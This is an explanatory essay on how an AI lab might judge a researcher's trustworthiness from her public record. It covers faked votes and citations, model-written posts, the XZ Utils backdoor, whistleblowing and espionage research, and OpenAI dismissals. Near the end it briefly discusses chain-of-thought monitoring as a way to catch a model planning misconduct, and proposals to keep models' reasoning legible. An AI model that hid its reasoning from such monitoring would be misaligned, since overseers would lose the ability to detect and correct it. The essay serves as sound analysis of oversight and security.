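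Integrity tests have other advantages over a public record. Every applicant answers the same questions, and the questions are about honesty. Our researcher chose her own subjects, and another applicant with an equally long record may have written about different ones, so the lab can't easily compare the two. A general impression from their posts is unlikely to predict misconduct better than a test designed for the purpose.

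But her posts contain actions as well as opinions, and an action can be closer to what the lab fears than any questionnaire answer. If she has twice published something a colleague told her in private, she has already done roughly what the lab is worried about, so it doesn't have to infer her behaviour from her attitudes.

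## How easily can a good record be faked or inflated?

So far the lab has assumed that the researcher wrote her own posts and that real readers voted for them. Somebody who wanted access to the lab's secrets could fake either. A false vote takes one click and a batch of false citations costs a small fee, but posing convincingly as a colleague can take years.

### Votes that attract more votes

A few false votes can raise a score by more than their own number, because later voters can see the score. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) measured this effect on a news site where users vote on each other's comments. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the site worked much like Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers gave randomly chosen comments a false upvote or downvote and left the others alone,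 so any later difference in the scores had to come from the false vote rather than the quality of the comments.

A false upvote made further upvotes 32 per cent more likely. It raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average, according to the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. False downvotes had no matching effect because other users corrected them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, described the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final score depends partly on who votes first.

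Suppose a researcher wrote 20 LessWrong posts that would each have reached 40 points. If the effect were the same there, one early false upvote on each would raise her total from 800 to about 1,000. The effect might well be smaller on LessWrong, because the herding varied by topic even on the original site and some LessWrong users deliberately vote to move a score towards what they think it should be. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, says that users should know about the bias, though its writer had largely come to accept karma after seeing how well the site used it.

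It is also hard to say where cheating begins. If a researcher tells ten friends about each new post and they upvote it within the hour, she gets the same advantage as someone with ten sockpuppets, but she may never have thought of this as manipulation.

### The Eugine_Nier case

LessWrong's best-known case of vote manipulation involved pushing scores down. In June 2014 a user, Jiro, complained of mass downvoting, and an administrator found that another user, Eugine_Nier, had downvoted more than half of Jiro's comments. The moderator who received this finding had powers meant for fighting spam and no policy to apply. The moderator therefore asked the community what to do, in the post *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?* (2014).

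On July 3 the moderator banned Eugine_Nier permanently. The moderator said Eugine_Nier had kept quiet through several public discussions of the problem until confronted with the evidence. As another user understood it, the moderator had asked for an explanation and heard nothing that excused the votes. The ban stopped Eugine_Nier from posting but not from voting, according to the announcement, *[moderator action] Eugine_Nier is now banned for mass downvote harassment* (2014). LessWrong fixed this three weeks later.

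Moderators later said that the same person kept returning under new names, including Azathoth123, Voiceofra and The_Lion, and repeating the behaviour. They banned those accounts too, but not always quickly, because they sometimes felt too tired to keep chasing new ones. In a later thread, *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin?*, users discussed limiting what each new account could do. One liked the idea that people would then have to write a half-decent post for every sockpuppet. Another expected the limits would only lead to more sockpuppets, and a third suggested turning off downvotes, or voting altogether, if the site couldn't undo mass voting.

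One user pointed out that any new account of Eugine_Nier's would soon gain karma, because the comments were valuable. A lab that looked up Eugine_Nier in early 2014 would have seen a productive member whose comments other people liked. It could not have seen how the account voted, because only the site's staff could check that.

Forum staff can spot vote manipulation more easily than a lab can. The EA Forum warns that it will almost certainly ban people for mass voting on one user's content or for voting on the same post from several accounts, and its software alerts staff to unusual patterns. These alerts can be wrong. One user who received a warning said they had read through a few people's comments to understand their thinking and had judged each comment separately. A lab that doubts a score could ask the moderators whether the votes looked odd.

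### Citations for sale

Faking citations takes only slightly more work than faking votes. For *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012), Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas wrote six documents under an invented author's name and put them on a university website. Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic papers, then added 774 citations to 129 papers by one research group, six for each. Those citations alone give anyone who wrote six of the papers an h-index of at least 6.

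For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues invented a scientist, had a language model write 20 papers for him, and created a Google Scholar profile. They then bought 50 citations from a company, which supplied them within weeks for a fairly small fee. Spread over seven papers, 50 citations are enough for an h-index of 7. The group also surveyed academics at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities. Most of those who answered said they considered citation counts when judging candidates, and over 60 per cent of these took the counts from Google Scholar.

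Crude purchases are easy to spot once someone looks. Ibrahim and colleagues picked five suspicious profiles and compared them with authors who had similar careers. In the year when each suspicious author's citations peaked, 96 per cent of the new citations on average were missing from Scopus, a database that accepts only vetted journals, compared with 43 per cent for the other authors. One two-page paper had a single reference in its text but listed 29 works by the same suspicious author in its bibliography. (The group chose the five profiles because they looked strange, so the comparison doesn't show how common the practice is.)

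Ibrahim and colleagues proposed a measure for finding such profiles, the citation concentration index. An author has an index of 10 if ten papers each cite at least ten of her works. Most authors in a random sample of 900 scored far lower, because hardly any paper cited them more than once. The five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45. An honest author can also have a high index, since a pioneer's papers are often cited together. The researchers therefore also considered what share of an author's citations came from papers that cited many of her works. On the combined measure, no Nobel laureate scored above 2, while four scientists involved in publishing scandals all scored above 5.

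A lab checking one researcher can, without an index, open a dozen of the papers that cite her and see whether they discuss her work. This would catch citations bought in bulk, but not a few friends who cite each other slightly too generously.

### When good writing became cheap

Until a few years ago, a long and careful post showed at least that somebody had spent time on it. Language models have weakened that inference, and the best measurements of this change come from a job market. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding work on Freelancer.com, where applicants send a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click records to estimate how long the applicant spent on the proposal.

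Before language models became common, employers favored well-tailored proposals. On a site where bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to favor these proposals, because they generally came from applicants who had put in more effort and were more likely to finish the job.

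In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted who would complete the work. Among proposals written with the site's tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These figures come from a model fitted to the earlier data, not from actual hiring after 2023. In the model, reputation on the site also appears to be a poor substitute for a good proposal, because workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

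An application takes minutes to write, whereas our researcher has been posting for ten years. A model could write several hundred posts in a day, but it couldn't have published them in 2016. Her older posts are still evidence of effort, but her recent ones are weaker evidence than they would have been without such models. The same goes for what she writes about secrecy. Writing a good statement of how she handles confidential information used to require thinking about the subject, but now anyone can get one from a chatbot before an interview.

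### LessWrong's rules on model-written text

LessWrong moderator Raemon estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts saying they had witnessed a chatbot awaken. A colleague's table showed an average closer to 8 a day, up from less than 1. Eight months later, Raemon was seeing fewer of these and more posts that looked like real research. A typical author described months of experiments done with ChatGPT on a model's inner workings, and the description sounded plausible at a glance. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these posts were legitimate.

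*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, an early version of the site's rules, told users not to submit model-written text with little or no editing. In 2026 the moderators replaced it with the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Text now counts as a model's output if a model wrote it, even if a person then edited it, or if a model substantially revised a person's draft. Authors must put such text in a labelled block. They may still use models for research, light editing and code. Software scans the rest of each post and automatically rejects the post if that text looks too much like a model's work. This now applies to established users as well as new ones. The rule is close to a complete ban for first-time posters.

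The moderators want posts to be testimony, so that readers can trust that the author wrote each claim and is as confident of it as the post suggests. A lab reading ten years of posts to learn about a person needs the same assurance. If a model supplied the sentence "I was surprised by this result", the lab learns nothing from it about what surprises the researcher.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models, objected that the policy seemed to cover several of his widely read posts. He often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose based on samples of his writing, and edits the result. The moderators looked at four of the posts and had no complaint, and their detection software scored all four at zero. So an author can use a model heavily, stand by every sentence, and pass the filter, and a skilled impostor could presumably pass it too.

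Authors sometimes misjudge their model-assisted text. Habryka said that many high-karma users had wrongly believed they could vouch for such text as if it were their own, though new users made the mistake more often. A commenter on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* had written two-thirds of a long series by dictating it to Claude and saw nothing wrong with the result. The commenter later called the cleaned-up transcripts basically useless to other readers and reported rewriting everything by hand.

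Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the 2026 policy's effect, but figures for other sites give some idea of what LessWrong is trying to keep out. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reported that between April and June 2026 models wrote 41 per cent of longer posts on LinkedIn, 31 per cent on Medium and 10 per cent on Substack. The data came from Pangram, which sells AI-detection software. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension had come across and agreed to share. These users may not read the same things as everyone else, and Pangram benefits if people worry about the problem.

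### Two years as "Jia Tan"

All of these methods make a record look better than it should. In the XZ Utils case, most of the record was real work. XZ Utils is free file-compression software that many versions of the Linux operating system include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. The dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
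| October 2021 | Someone using the name "Jia Tan" sends the project a small, harmless improvement. |
| February 2022 | Collin accepts a contribution from Jia Tan for the first time. |
| April to June 2022 | "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand the project over. He mentions long-term mental health problems. |
| June 29, 2022 | Collin writes that Jia Tan is "practically a co-maintainer already". |
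| December 2022 | Jia Tan can now change the software directly. |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a new version for the first time, and arranges to receive the reports from Google's automated bug testing. |
| February 2024 | Jia Tan hides a backdoor in files used for testing and publishes a version that contains it. |
| March 2024 | "Hans Jansen" and other unknown accounts urge Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the latest release. |
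| March 28–29, 2024 | Andres Freund warns Debian and other Linux distributors privately about the backdoor, then the public. |

The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on an affected computer without logging in. It had reached some test versions of Linux, but LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reported that Freund had apparently caught it before anyone could exploit it.

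Jia Tan took 14 months to get direct access to the software and almost 14 more to misuse it. Until then the account had many of the signs a lab might look for in a stranger: competent work, persistence, one consistent name and a public endorsement from the person who knew the project best. Collin also gave Jia Tan responsibility in small steps, as Anthropic has done with METR. Small steps can reveal carelessness, but a patient attacker has good reason to handle each one perfectly, just as the weak monopolist keeps fighting to protect its reputation.

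Independent evidence of who Jia Tan was is harder to find. The timeline lists no employer, no meeting in person, and no work under that name before October 2021. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin had never appeared elsewhere online, even in stolen data, so they were probably fake. If so, the only real person who vouched for Jia Tan was Collin, an exhausted volunteer whom those accounts had been urging to accept help.

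The XZ Utils attack took patience but not necessarily much money. Even if it occupied one programmer full time at $200,000 a year, the 28 months before the backdoor would have cost about $467,000. A government or a competitor might pay far more than that for a leading lab's training methods. Still, a great many volunteers are honest, and this case is famous partly because such a long deception was unusual. It is better evidence that two years of good work can hide bad intentions than of how often this happens.

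### False remote workers

Others have faked employees on a much larger scale, though less patiently. North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities. In July 2025 the US Justice Department announced that an Arizona woman had been sentenced to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the employers' laptops in her home so that the workers seemed to be logging in from the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

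These workers only had to get through a hiring process. Our researcher's record would have been much harder for them to build, because it took ten years of impressing a community of specialists. They could more easily have impersonated her. If the lab knows her only from her posts and a few emails, someone else could write to it in her name. The lab can easily guard against that, for instance by asking her to confirm the exchange from her forum account. It should also check that the person on the video call is the one who wrote the posts.

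### What is hard to fake

The best protection against fakery is a record that began before anyone had much reason to fake it. In 2016, few people would have expected LessWrong posts to help them get a job at an AI lab, and no language model could have written good ones. As far as anyone knows, Jia Tan's record began only when the plan to backdoor XZ Utils did.

Old post dates need checking too. In 2019 an archived copy of one web forum showed a user with 74 posts. The same account later showed 2,891, including some that somebody had added afterwards and dated three years before the account existed. A lab can compare a researcher's early posts with independent archives, and look for a sudden change of style or interests that might mean the account has a new owner.

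Live argument with experts is another good test. A researcher who wrote her own posts can explain, without seeing the questions beforehand, why she abandoned an approach in 2019 or what she would now change in her most popular post. This works best face to face or on a call, because a language model can draft the replies in a written exchange.

Co-authors who have worked with her in person are also hard to invent if they have independent careers. A faker would have to get real people to lie for her or invent several people along with their careers. A phone call would have exposed the accounts that supported Jia Tan.

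These checks can establish that the researcher is a real person who did her own work, but they can't rule out harmful intent. An attacker could recruit a genuine researcher, whose record would not need to be faked.

### Writing for applause

An honest author can also end up with a misleading record. Suppose the researcher's technical corrections usually earn 30 karma, while her posts criticising AI labs earn 150. She believes everything she writes. After a few years she writes mostly criticism, because she enjoys the response and hears from more people who agree with her. A lab that reads her posts may think she is angrier about secrecy than she is, because it can't see the calmer posts she didn't write.

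A researcher's public writing can also be distorted in a lab's favour. If she hopes the lab will invite her in, she may start writing warmly about responsible disclosure and stop complaining about non-disclosure agreements, without lying. The opinions she published before she wanted anything from a lab are then the better guide, even if they are less flattering to the lab.

The lab can also look for places where she disagreed with her readers. If she defended a lab's right to keep something confidential while they were downvoting her, she probably meant it. A comment with a score of −12 may therefore be better evidence of her views than a post with a score of 200, although some people take unpopular positions because they enjoy arguing.

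## Do people with strong moral convictions break confidences more often?

Suppose the researcher has written for ten years that advanced AI could kill a great many people, and the lab believes she means it. One manager worries that she would break confidentiality if she thought lives depended on it. Another thinks someone who takes right and wrong so seriously is especially unlikely to break a promise.

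Both managers have a reasonable case. The first can argue that the researcher's belief gives her a motive to break confidence that most visitors lack. If she thinks a concealed flaw in a model could kill a million people, and that publishing the evidence would cut the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point, then publishing saves 1,000 lives on average, and a confidentiality agreement looks minor in comparison. The second can reply that she worries about AI because she is conscientious, and that this also makes her keep her word. She would guard an infohazard with particular care because she believes it is dangerous. If she disagreed with the lab, she would say so openly or resign rather than secretly send documents to a journalist.

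Even someone who decides by that sort of arithmetic may keep the secret. If a leak led labs to shut out safety researchers, and this raised the chance of the disaster by 0.2 percentage points, the leak would cause 2,000 deaths on average and prevent only 1,000. Other people don't do such sums, because they think a promise binds them even when breaking it would do some good. Two researchers who are equally frightened of AI could therefore make different decisions about whether to leak the same document.

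### Moral conviction and authority

The psychologist Linda Skitka has studied how moral convictions differ from other strong opinions. People tend to regard a moral conviction as true for everyone, whatever the law or the majority says. Skitka, Bauman and Lytle (2009) surveyed Americans before and after a Supreme Court ruling on physician-assisted suicide. Those with stronger moral convictions about the issue had less trust in the Court to decide it correctly and were less willing to accept the ruling as final.

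This partly supports the first manager. A researcher with a moral conviction about AI probably won't consider a danger acceptable just because the lab's executives have decided it is. But the people in the survey could reject the Court's ruling without breaking a promise to anybody. Keeping promises can also be a moral conviction, and someone who holds it firmly might refuse to leak even if a friend, a journalist or a whole community urged her to.

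### Who reports wrongdoing?

There is more evidence about whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing within their own group to someone who could act on it. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) proposes that potential whistleblowers have to choose between fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, and loyalty, which favours their own group.

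In their first study, 83 people said how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a relative. People who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report, with a correlation of 0.28. Neither the fairness score nor the loyalty score significantly predicted willingness on its own. If the same holds for our researcher, a lab would learn little from her passionate posts about justice unless it also knew how much she cares about loyalty.

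Waytz and colleagues then had people write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse, and repeated the questions about the seven offences. On a seven-point scale, willingness to report averaged 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays. A second experiment with 151 people found a smaller gap, 4.67 against 4.30. In the first experiment, the essays made the most difference when the offender was a relative (4.44 against 3.56) and hardly any when the offender was a stranger. Loyalty may therefore do less to restrain a visitor who has just met the lab's staff than an employee who has worked with them for years.

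Only the last experiment measured what people did. In it, 157 online workers wrote about fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw a sloppy piece of typing, supposedly by the previous participant. The fairness group was more willing to recommend blocking that person from future studies and to report a breach of the rules (4.36, versus 3.72 for the loyalty group). But participants risked nothing by reporting a stranger's bad typing, and they revealed no secret. In a newspaper article about the research, Waytz and colleagues warned that the findings did not mean a five-minute writing task would make government contractors leak confidential information.

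In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) used a 2010 survey that the US government sent to 71,970 of its employees, of whom 42,020 replied. In the previous year, 3,770 of the respondents had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency. Of these, 1,764 had told someone with the power to act and 1,312 had told nobody. Most of the others had told only friends, family or colleagues.

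Dungan and colleagues compared 14 possible influences on whether people reported wrongdoing. The strongest was concern for others, which the survey measured through statements about serving the public and defending other people's rights despite ridicule. Each extra point on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32. Among employees who either reported or stayed silent, 57 per cent reported. For an employee with that average chance of reporting, one more point of concern for others would raise it to about 64 per cent. One more point of concern about loyalty, on a four-point scale, would lower it from 57 to about 54 per cent. The loyalty result became marginal once the researchers allowed for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost.

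So people with stronger moral concerns do seem to speak up more. But whom they told matters a great deal to a lab:

| Where the 1,764 whistleblowers reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Only inside (a supervisor, senior official or the agency's inspector general) | 1,405 |
| Both inside and outside | 272 |
| Only outside | 87 |

About 95 per cent of them had told someone inside. The outside recipients included the police, members of Congress and official watchdogs as well as the news media, so even the 87 may have made protected disclosures. An employee who tells her supervisor that a contractor is wasting public money hasn't broken a confidence. People with more concern for others were slightly more likely to go outside, but the difference wasn't significant. These results fit the second manager's view at least as well as the first's.

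However, the employees were describing their own past behaviour, and someone who had reported a colleague might afterwards have described herself as more public-spirited. Dungan and colleagues therefore asked 150 workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing. Concern for others and loyalty were again the strongest predictors, and this time the only significant ones, but the workers were only saying what they would do in an imaginary case.

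People's answers about imaginary cases can be a misleading guide to what they actually do. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to people's intention to report than to actual reporting. In the government survey, for example, employees who feared retaliation said they would be less likely to report, but fear of retaliation did not predict whether employees who had seen wrongdoing had reported it.

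*Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) objects that researchers repeatedly claim, with little evidence, that intentions don't predict whistleblowing. This is a good reason not to ignore stated intentions altogether, but a lab still can't turn a stated intention into a probability of whistleblowing.

### Why Americans have spied and leaked

Whistleblowing research reveals little about people who sell secrets, since nobody in these studies had the chance to sell one. For that, a lab can look at spies. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, to 2015, examined 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offences. The study comes from a US defence research centre that works on the vetting of staff. It groups people by when they began, and gives each a main motive:

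| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Others, such as pleasing someone or coercion | 16% | 12% | 12% |

Herbig counts ideology under divided loyalties, which means putting another country or a cause before the United States. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, who spied for Cuba for three decades without pay because they believed in its revolution, belong in that category. So does someone who helps a foreign government out of attachment to the country where he grew up. The share of recent spies who acted on a moral conviction must therefore be lower than the 35 per cent with divided loyalties. Herbig also thinks divided loyalties became more common partly because the study now covers more kinds of offence, including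 leaks and breaches of export law.

Most people in the latest group had more than one motive. Disgruntlement, or resentment over treatment by an employer, was the main motive for 10 of the 67 but played some part for 20. A wish for recognition was the main motive for one person and a contributing motive for 18. A lab that looks only for zealots could overlook a researcher who feels undervalued.

These figures have serious limits. Herbig could include only people whom the authorities had identified, so the most careful spies may be missing. Her team worked from published sources and had to judge which motive came first. Spies also tend to give flattering accounts of their motives after they are caught. The most serious limit is that the study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether strong ties to another country or cause are a sign of danger. They would be a strong sign if only 5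 per cent of honest officials with access to secrets had such ties, but no sign if 35 per cent did.

Leakers are even scarcer in the data. Only seven of the 209 were prosecuted for leaks, although leaking is common. From 2005 to 2009, government agencies referred 153 leaks to the US Justice Department, which opened 26 cases, identified 14 suspects and indicted nobody. Although the seven cases can illustrate how leaks happen, they aren't enough to establish what most leakers are like.

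Shamai Leibowitz is the one who most resembles the person the first manager fears. He blogged about political activism and moral and religious questions, and in 2009 he was working as a contract Hebrew translator for the FBI. He gave another blogger about 200 pages of secret transcripts of conversations at the Israeli embassy in Washington. He feared that Israel would attack Iran and thought its lobbying in America went too far. The blogger called him a patriot and a whistleblower. Leibowitz pleaded guilty and told the judge that he had let his "idealism and misguided patriotism" get ahead of him.

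Stephen Jin-Woo Kim, an expert on North Korea's nuclear weapons, seemed a much safer choice. He tended to avoid journalists and had told colleagues he was worried about leaks. Then a State Department press officer asked him to talk to a Fox News reporter, and the two stayed in touch. Prosecutors accused Kim of giving the reporter the contents of a top-secret report. He told the FBI that he had not deliberately discussed the report but might have inadvertently confirmed something. In the same interview, he described the appeal of "someone" who "values my views, listens up". He later pleaded guilty to disclosing national defence information. His case suggests that even someone who disapproves of leaking can start to leak because he wants an attentive listener.

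### What Edward Snowden wrote about leakers

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, gave journalists classified documents about its surveillance programmes. He said that government secrecy had prompted him to act. When Herbig's study appeared four years later, the United States had charged him but no court had tried him. (He is not one of the 209.)

Reporters soon traced Snowden's past writing on Ars Technica, a technology website, where a user called TheTrueHOOHA had been active since 2001. The username and personal details matched Snowden's. In January 2009 this user was furious that the New York Times had reported on a secret American programme against Iran's nuclear facilities. "You don't put that [expletive] in the NEWSPAPER," he wrote in an online chat, according to The Japan Times' *Snowden had contempt for leakers* (2013). Star Tribune's *Commenter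 with Snowden's screen name assailed leakers* (2013) reported that he also told a friend leakers "should be shot". Snowden was 25 at the time, and the CIA had reportedly posted him to Geneva.

An employer who read those messages in 2009 would probably have thought he was one of the people least likely to leak. But few employers could have found them, because he wrote under a pseudonym and Ars Technica published the chat logs only after his disclosures.

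Snowden's public forum posts were more mixed, and a reader could have found both warning signs and reassurance in them. BuzzFeed News' *Edward Snowden's Online Past Revealed* counted 753 posts, on subjects from exercise to programming. In 2003 he asked how to hide his activity on the internet, as many people interested in technology do. In another post he regretted the leak of an unfinished video game. He also complained about "pervasive government secrecy" and society's "unquestioning obedience towards spooky types". Truthdig's *The Making of Edward Snowden* dates his concern about government secrecy to February 2010, a little over a year after the angry chat.

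One explanation is that Snowden changed his mind. According to the subheading of Salon's *Birth of a whistle-blower* (2014), an extract from a book about him, he supported government secrecy until he saw how it really worked. If so, his chat logs couldn't have revealed in 2009 an opinion he didn't yet hold. The other explanation is that his views had changed less than they seemed to. According to Fox News' *Snowden thought leakers should be shot, 2009 chat logs reveal*, the article published with the logs expressed doubt that they showed a complete reversal. In 2009 he was condemning people who exposed an operation against a foreign government, whereas many of the documents he later leaked concerned surveillance of communications at home. Someone can consistently want foreign operations kept secret and domestic surveillance made public. As Ajzen and Fishbein would have predicted, his attitude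 to one kind of secret was a poor guide to what he would do with another.

This is only one case, and it became famous partly because of the irony. Many people have said that leakers deserve punishment and then kept every secret they knew. Still, the case is a good reason not to treat a researcher's condemnation of leaks as a guarantee that she won't leak, especially if she wrote it before she saw anything that troubled her.

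### When would conviction lead to disclosure?

The lab can't do much about the researcher's convictions, but it can affect how she acts on them. In the government survey, employees who thought their organisation was fair were more likely to report wrongdoing only internally. Each extra point on a five-point fairness scale multiplied the odds of doing so by 1.17, which would raise an 80 per cent chance to about 82 per cent. Training employees in how to report wrongdoing, and in their rights if they did, had a similar effect. Both effects are modest, and the fairness ratings may partly result from how reports were handled. Someone whose supervisor ignored her report might go to Congress and also rate the agency as unfair.

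A working internal channel also eases the choice between loyalties. van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowing often involves conflicting loyalties, such as to a team and to a wider group. If our researcher can take a safety problem to someone at the lab who has the power to delay a release, she can serve both the lab and the public by reporting it. She may have to choose between them if that person can only record the problem.

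She also needs to feel that somebody is listening. The evidence for this is thinner, and comes mainly from Kim's explanation and from Herbig's cases, where resentment and a wish for recognition played a part. Still, a researcher who raises a concern, hears nothing for three months and then meets a sympathetic journalist is plausibly a greater risk than one whose manager explained why the lab disagreed with her. The lab doesn't have to accept every warning, but it should be able to tell her what it did about hers.

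The content of the secret probably matters most. She might learn three things during her visit: a training method that makes models much more capable, the date of the next launch, and the fact that the lab left a failed safety test out of a public report. Her fear of AI gives her a strong reason to protect the training method, since publishing it could help other companies build the systems she fears. She has no moral reason to reveal the launch date unless she thinks the launch is dangerous. Her convictions are most likely to outweigh her promise in the case of the failed test, because hiding it could cause exactly the harm she has warned about for ten years. The public might also want her to disclose it. If the law protects a report to a regulator, she may be able to act on her convictions without breaching confidentiality.

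The lab cannot tell from any of this whether she would sell the training method to a competitor. She might if she needed money badly enough or had stopped believing what she used to write.

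## What do the known breaches and dismissals at AI labs show?

AI labs have seldom publicly accused anyone of mishandling their secrets. The best-known cases since 2024 involve eight people. A jury has convicted one, a Google engineer who was building a business in China. The cases against the other seven rest mainly on a lab's accusations, which at least four of them dispute.

| Date | Lab and person | Allegation | Earlier public stance on AI safety | Established | Disputed or unknown |
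|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Google: Linwei Ding | Copied files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies | None reported | A jury convicted him in January 2026 | His lawyers argued that the files were not trade secrets |
| April 2024 | OpenAI: Leopold Aschenbrenner | Leaked information | Had warned that too few people worked on alignment | He sent a document to three outside researchers | Whether it was confidential, and whether it was the real reason for his dismissal |
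| April 2024 | OpenAI: Pavel Izmailov | Leaked information | Had worked on OpenAI's safety research | OpenAI reportedly dismissed him | What he allegedly leaked |
| August 2025 | xAI: Xuechen Li | Copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI | None reported | xAI sued him | The accusation itself, which a lawsuit doesn't prove |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: an unnamed employee | Used confidential information on prediction markets | Unknown | OpenAI dismissed the employee | The employee's side of the story |
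| October 2026 | OpenAI: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang | Broke rules on handling sensitive information | All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI | Korbak used Signal, a messaging app OpenAI had not approved, for some of his work | Whether any secret left the company, and why OpenAI dismissed them |

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's document

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than humans. After an internal investigation, OpenAI dismissed him and Izmailov, who had moved from that team to work on models' reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner gave his own account two months later in an interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

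He said that in 2023 he wrote a document of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached human-level AI. He sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at the company then. He had first checked it for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in the version he sent, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He didn't think this was a secret, because Sam Altman talked about such dates in public.

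Aschenbrenner believed the real reason for his dismissal was an earlier memo, in which he had argued that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and methods. The company gave him a formal warning for sending the memo to some board members. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of just warning him again. Before the dismissal, a lawyer also asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

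OpenAI replied that his security concerns, including those he took to the board, had not led to his dismissal. It also disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

Both sides agree that he sent the document and mostly dispute whether he was allowed to. His argument about the dates is reasonable but not conclusive. When a chief executive mentions a date on stage, listeners can take it as a guess or a boast, but an internal document that plans around the same date confirms that the company believes it. An employee could honestly miss that difference. If he did, he was indiscreet, but nobody appears to have accused him of selling anything or of sending the document to a journalist.

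The question about loyalty is harder to interpret. Someone who tells the board about a security weakness may think he is being loyal to the company, while the executives he bypassed may think he is being disloyal. The question also followed the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when 95 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding his return. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Aschenbrenner appears not to have signed it.

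His public writing wouldn't have helped OpenAI predict any of this. In 2023 he published an essay arguing that hardly anyone was working seriously on alignment. After his dismissal he published a long series of essays calling for labs to guard their secrets much more closely. The first manager in the previous section would have worried about him because of his convictions, though one of the strongest was that secrets leaked from OpenAI too easily.

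### The three dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI said much less about its reasons the next time it dismissed safety researchers. Mowshowitz suggested that the Aschenbrenner case might have influenced this, since OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly which action it fired him for and had looked worse as a result.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang lost their jobs at OpenAI on October 1, 2026. Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and been an intern at OpenAI. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, all three worked on a paper about chains of thought, the working notes that many models write before they answer. People can read these notes to see whether a model is planning something it shouldn't, and the paper called on the industry to preserve this ability.

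The three had also been outspoken on X, and Mowshowitz collected some of their posts. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Wang had written that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so. None of these posts mentions disclosing a secret, so by Ajzen and Fishbein's rule they are weak evidence about whether the three would disclose one.

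#### How the investigation began

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing new designs for models that would reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal in which he asked companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

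By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

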